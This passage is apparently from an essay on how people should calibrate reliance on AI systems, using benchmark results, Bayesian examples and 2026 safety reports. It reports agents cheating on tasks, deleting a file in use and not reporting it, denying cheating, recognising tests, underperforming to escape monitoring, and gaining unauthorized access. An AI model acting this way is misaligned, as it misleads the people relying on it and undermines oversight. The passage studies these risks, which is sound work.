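*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests whether language models rely sensibly on imperfect partners. Chu and Huang wrote 324 scenarios covering 23 kinds of collaboration. Each scenario involves three decisions in a row and states all the probabilities and costs, so they could calculate the best choice at every step.

In one scenario, the model has to assign three jobs, the first and last in domain X and the second in domain Y. In each domain, its partner has a 70% chance of being good, which means it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it is weak and succeeds 30% of the time. The model can delegate a job to the partner for free and see the result, or buy a backup that guarantees success but reveals nothing about the partner. For the three jobs in order, failures cost 4, 8 and 12, and backups cost 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. After the first job,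 a software change has a 40% chance of redrawing the partner's ability in X, with good and weak equally likely.

If the partner succeeds at the first job, the chance that it is good at X rises to 87.5%, and the software change then lowers it to 72.5%. Delegating the last job would then cost 3.18 on average, so the model should delegate it. If the partner fails, delegating the last job would cost 5.88, so the model should buy the backup. Seeing the first result reduces the average cost of the last job from 3.5 to 3.27, so it is worth 0.23. The result of the Y job is worth nothing because it has no bearing on X, so if the partner succeeds at X and then fails at Y, the model should still delegate the last job.

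OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the seven models tested, made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of the scenarios. The weakest, Qwen3.8 27B, did so in 56.5%. Poor formatting explains part of the gap, since Chu and Huang ended a run and counted an error whenever they couldn't read a model's answer. This happened in at least 49 of the 141 scenarios that Qwen failed.

Many of the other errors involved paying for information. In 74 scenarios, the model could test one of two partners before one of them might be replaced. Testing was a mistake in 32 of these. Sol never made this mistake, but the other six models bought 108 needless tests between them. Of these tests, 61 would have been useless even if they were free, because no result could have led to a better choice later. In another scenario, six models paid 0.30 for a test that saved 0.046. All but one of the 108 tests were of the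 partner that was certain to stay. Even a partner that will stay is not worth testing if one would use it in the same way whatever the result.

The models also passed up information they could have gained from ordinary work. In a route-planning scenario, a model could reserve the routes of two advisers or rely on one of them. Reserving both had a slightly lower immediate cost (1.837 against 1.860), but it revealed only whether at least one route had worked. Later choices were therefore worse, and the total cost was 9.28 instead of 8.68. Claude Haiku 4.5 took the immediate saving in all 15 scenarios with this structure, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 14. Seven of the 15 had a counterpart in which an audit provided similar information. Sonnet bought the audit in all seven counterparts, but passed up the information in all seven matching scenarios where it came from the work itself.

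Responding to evidence was easier for the agents than responding by the right amount. In one test, the best policy was to keep a partner on the default contract after a success and move it to a performance contract after a failure. Sonnet and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. They were right to become more cautious after a failure, but they paid for too much protection in both cases.

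In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probability of each of the partner's hidden states. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Among 396 pairs of readable answers from all seven models, 18 decisions improved and 10 got worse. Each model answered only once per condition, and language models often vary from one run to the next, so some of these changes may be unrelated to the probabilities.

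In the benchmark, information about a partner didn't settle how far to rely on it. A model given the exact probabilities still had to work out what to do with them, and the answer depended on costs, the number of jobs left and what each choice would reveal. Helping the partner whose reliability would improve most isn't always best either. In an assembly scenario, help would have raised one partner's success rate by 22.5 percentage points and the other's by 15.75, but helping the first cost more overall because later work depended more on the second.

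Sierra and Debenham could still say that trust is only information and that reliance is a separate decision. That is consistent with everything Chu and Huang found, but it makes trust less useful than Sierra and Debenham hoped, because an agent must also know how much each outcome matters before it can act on a trust value.

Sol's score suggests that the best models can do the arithmetic when given the rules, but outside a benchmark, a user has to find the probabilities first.

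### Advice that repeats what the user knows

A user who combines an AI system's opinion with her own also has to know how much new information that opinion adds. Suppose a doctor reads a patient's file and considers a diagnosis 80% likely, which is odds of 4 to 1. An AI system reads the same file and gives the same figure. If the doctor assumes the two opinions are independent, she multiplies the odds and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the system relied on the same facts in the same way, the correct figure is still 80%. This error, called correlation neglect, would lead her to treat the patient by mistake if she should treat only above 90%.

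Kong and colleagues model reliance on an AI system using clues, each of which is independent evidence about a yes-or-no question. The person holds some clues and the system holds others, and the overlap is the share of the system's clues that the person already has. Each side adds up the log likelihood ratios of its clues, and the person combines the two totals. One parameter describes how much she allows for the overlap. Another, which they call trust, is the weight she gives the system's evidence, where 1 is full weight.

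For example, a worker with 12 equally strong clues might be right 84.1% of the time. An AI system with four of the same clues would be right 72% of the time on its own, but it adds no information to hers. If she gives its advice full weight, she counts those four clues twice, and her accuracy falls to 82.7%. A system with only one of her clues would lower her accuracy less, to 83.4%, so a more capable AI system can leave a worker less accurate than a less capable one would. Distrust reduces the harm. If she gives the four-clue system's advice a quarter of full weight, she is right 84.0% of the time.

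These losses are small. In this model, a worker who gives full weight to advice is never more than about 1.4 percentage points less accurate than she would be alone. The model assumes that yes and no are equally likely beforehand and that she picks the more probable answer, so double-counting matters only when it changes her answer. Double-counting can do more damage when the threshold is high, as it was for the doctor.

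A more capable system doesn't necessarily give more novel advice. If it improves by picking up more clues at random from the same pool, its expected overlap with a given person stays the same. Kong and colleagues therefore suggest training systems to supply what their users lack, which could help even if the systems became no more accurate.

Kong and colleagues' data come from ChatBench, in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's evidence only about 29% of the weight it deserved. People using GPT-4o would have done better to accept every answer it gave. The best level of trust would have added an estimated 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. The data are much less informative about correlation neglect, because the overlap was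 too small to estimate precisely how far people allowed for it.

### How far a record reaches

Users usually have to estimate a current AI system's probability of failure from its record. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a large set of such records, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and never reported it.

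The table applies the programmer's costs to some of these rates. Two come from the tracker and the rest from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The calculation assumes that the system would cheat as often on her tasks, that cheating is the only way it fails and that each instance of cheating costs her 100.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Best choice if reviews find all of it | Best choice if they find half |
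|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Rely | Rely |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Rely | Rely |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Review | Rely |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Review | Review |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Review | Do it herself |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Review | Do it herself |

The last column is probably more realistic, because an agent that cheats often produces work that looks successful. Someone who reviewed only the finished work would not notice the other team's missing file. Even at a low rate of 0.8% per task, an agent that works independently on 100 tasks has a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

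An AI system's track record may not carry over to other versions. The three Google models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a user who expected one model's rate could be badly wrong after switching to another. Sometimes versions are similar. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cybersecurity tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, in which three successive OpenAI models cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of 475 runs each. These differences are small enough to be chance. An earlier version's record is therefore a reasonable base rate for a new one, but it should count for less than the same number of observations of the new version.

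GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the 12.6% rate, made nearly perfect choices in Chu and Huang's benchmark. It can calculate very well how far to rely on others, but that doesn't make it safe to rely on. AISI also found that most of the models wouldn't admit to cheating when asked. It describes its rates as lower bounds because the cheating detector may miss some cases.

An AI system's results on one kind of task may be a poor guide to its results on another. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a cheating rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 on CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's test. In Gray Swan's test, the same model cheated 4.1% of the time. Assuming her reviews find everything, the programmer should review unread code if the rate is 11% but not if it is 4.1%, so her choice depends on which test is more like her work. Ding and colleagues had a similar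 problem. They set the chatbot's initial trustworthiness at 0.925, its score on a general knowledge benchmark, although nobody had measured how well it did hiring, financial or legal work. With that value, their program classed every participant as trusting the chatbot too little before anyone had used it.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment at Anthropic that produced a sharper difference between tasks. Researchers trained a model in a way that taught it to cheat on programming tasks, and it also began to deceive and to sabotage work. They then tried to correct it with standard training based on human feedback, after which it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when programming. A long record of good conversations with that model would have been like the Y job in Chu and Huang's scenario.

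Rare and very costly failures are a harder problem. If an error could cost the programmer 20 million instead of 100, she should use unread code only if the chance of an error is below one in a million. By Laplace's rule, she would need about a million clean runs to reach that figure. A more favourable starting estimate would reduce the number of runs needed, but most of her confidence would then come from that estimate rather than the record.

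Even a huge number of observations may contain few relevant ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, a rate of one incident per 120 million transcripts. But in most of those transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to gain such access. Anthropic had earlier searched 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and found three of the four incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. A user estimating the risk of a particular task has to decide which group the task belongs to, and that choice changes the estimate by a factor of about 2,500.

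### Systems that recognize a test

Test results are also weaker evidence if a system can tell that it is being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models sometimes recognized an evaluation and changed their behaviour, and that the company thinks this may happen more often than researchers realize. Anthropic also thinks a model might deliberately do badly on a test, for instance to be monitored less.

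Suppose a sound system never misbehaves and a flawed one misbehaves in 20% of the runs it doesn't recognize as tests. If the flawed system never recognizes tests, 50 tests without misbehaviour favour the sound system by about 70,000 to 1. If it recognizes 90% of tests, it misbehaves in only 2% of them, and 50 clean tests favour the sound system by about 2.7 to 1. If it recognizes every test, the likelihood ratio is 1 however many tests it passes, as it was for Elm's small orders.

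Bad results are still informative. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, is a fair inference, because a system that cheats when it has little to gain has shown that it is willing to cheat. Good conduct at low stakes is much weaker evidence of how a system will behave at high stakes.

### Evidence other than conduct

When users can't tell a sound system from a flawed one by its conduct, they need other evidence. A buyer could look at a supplier's incentives, but an AI system has no money to forfeit, so any bond has to come from its developer. If the developer agreed to pay 60 of the programmer's loss of 100, her threshold for using code without a review would fall from 80% to 50%. The code would be no better at first, but the developer would have a reason to improve it. Hardin's account of trust also fits the developer quite well,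 since the developer wants to keep its customers. But these incentives give little assurance about failures that customers never notice or that are too large for any company to pay for.

Training gives the system itself a kind of incentive. IT Brew explains that developers now often reward models for results that a program can verify, which can teach the models to look for loopholes. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, adds that this training may also inadvertently teach them to hide their actions from monitors. So users have reason to be most careful when a system can score well on an easily measured result without doing the job.

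Anthropic's experiment shows more directly that knowing how a model was trained can improve predictions based on its record. Models that learned to take shortcuts during training became far more likely to lie and commit sabotage when their instructions strictly forbade shortcuts, but this side effect largely disappeared when the instructions allowed them. Two models might therefore cheat equally often on programming tasks but behave very differently elsewhere, and someone who knew how they were trained could predict which was more dangerous. However, most users don't have access to these details, and nobody can yet deduce exactly what a model will do from how it was trained.

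Researchers can also inspect a model's internal computations, which might reveal a hidden aim even if the model behaves faultlessly. However, it is hard to know how reliable an inspection is. Suppose a method flags 80% of flawed models and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. If a model initially had a 10% chance of being flawed, a clean result would reduce that to 2.7%. But researchers can measure that 80% detection rate only on models they already know are flawed, most of which they made flawed on purpose. If the method caught only 30% of models whose flaws arose by accident, a clean result would reduce the chance only to 8.9%.

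Developers combine several of these kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four grounds for thinking it very unlikely that its models have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. They are experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to cause problems, the nature of the training Anthropic actually used, and its tests of the finished models. Their combined strength depends on how much they overlap. If each cut the odds of misalignment by a factor of five, and all four were independent, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 625. If experience with earlier models and tests of the new ones turned out to be the same evidence, because both depend on tests that models can recognize, the factor would be 125. Someone who still used 625 would be counting the same evidence twice, as the doctor did.

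METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low in July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto their review, though it removed nothing.

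In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, this is confidence in a lack of ability. It can be a good reason to rely on a system, because a user needn't worry about the motives of something that couldn't carry out the harm. But this reason gets weaker as new versions become more capable, and the evidence about motives doesn't automatically get stronger to compensate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again judged that the catastrophic risk in July had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

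For the programmer, by contrast, greater capability is a reason to rely on a system more for everyday code, because a more capable system will probably make fewer honest mistakes. Any current system can already cause her a loss of 100, so its limits don't protect her. But the same improvement removes the main reason for thinking that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe.
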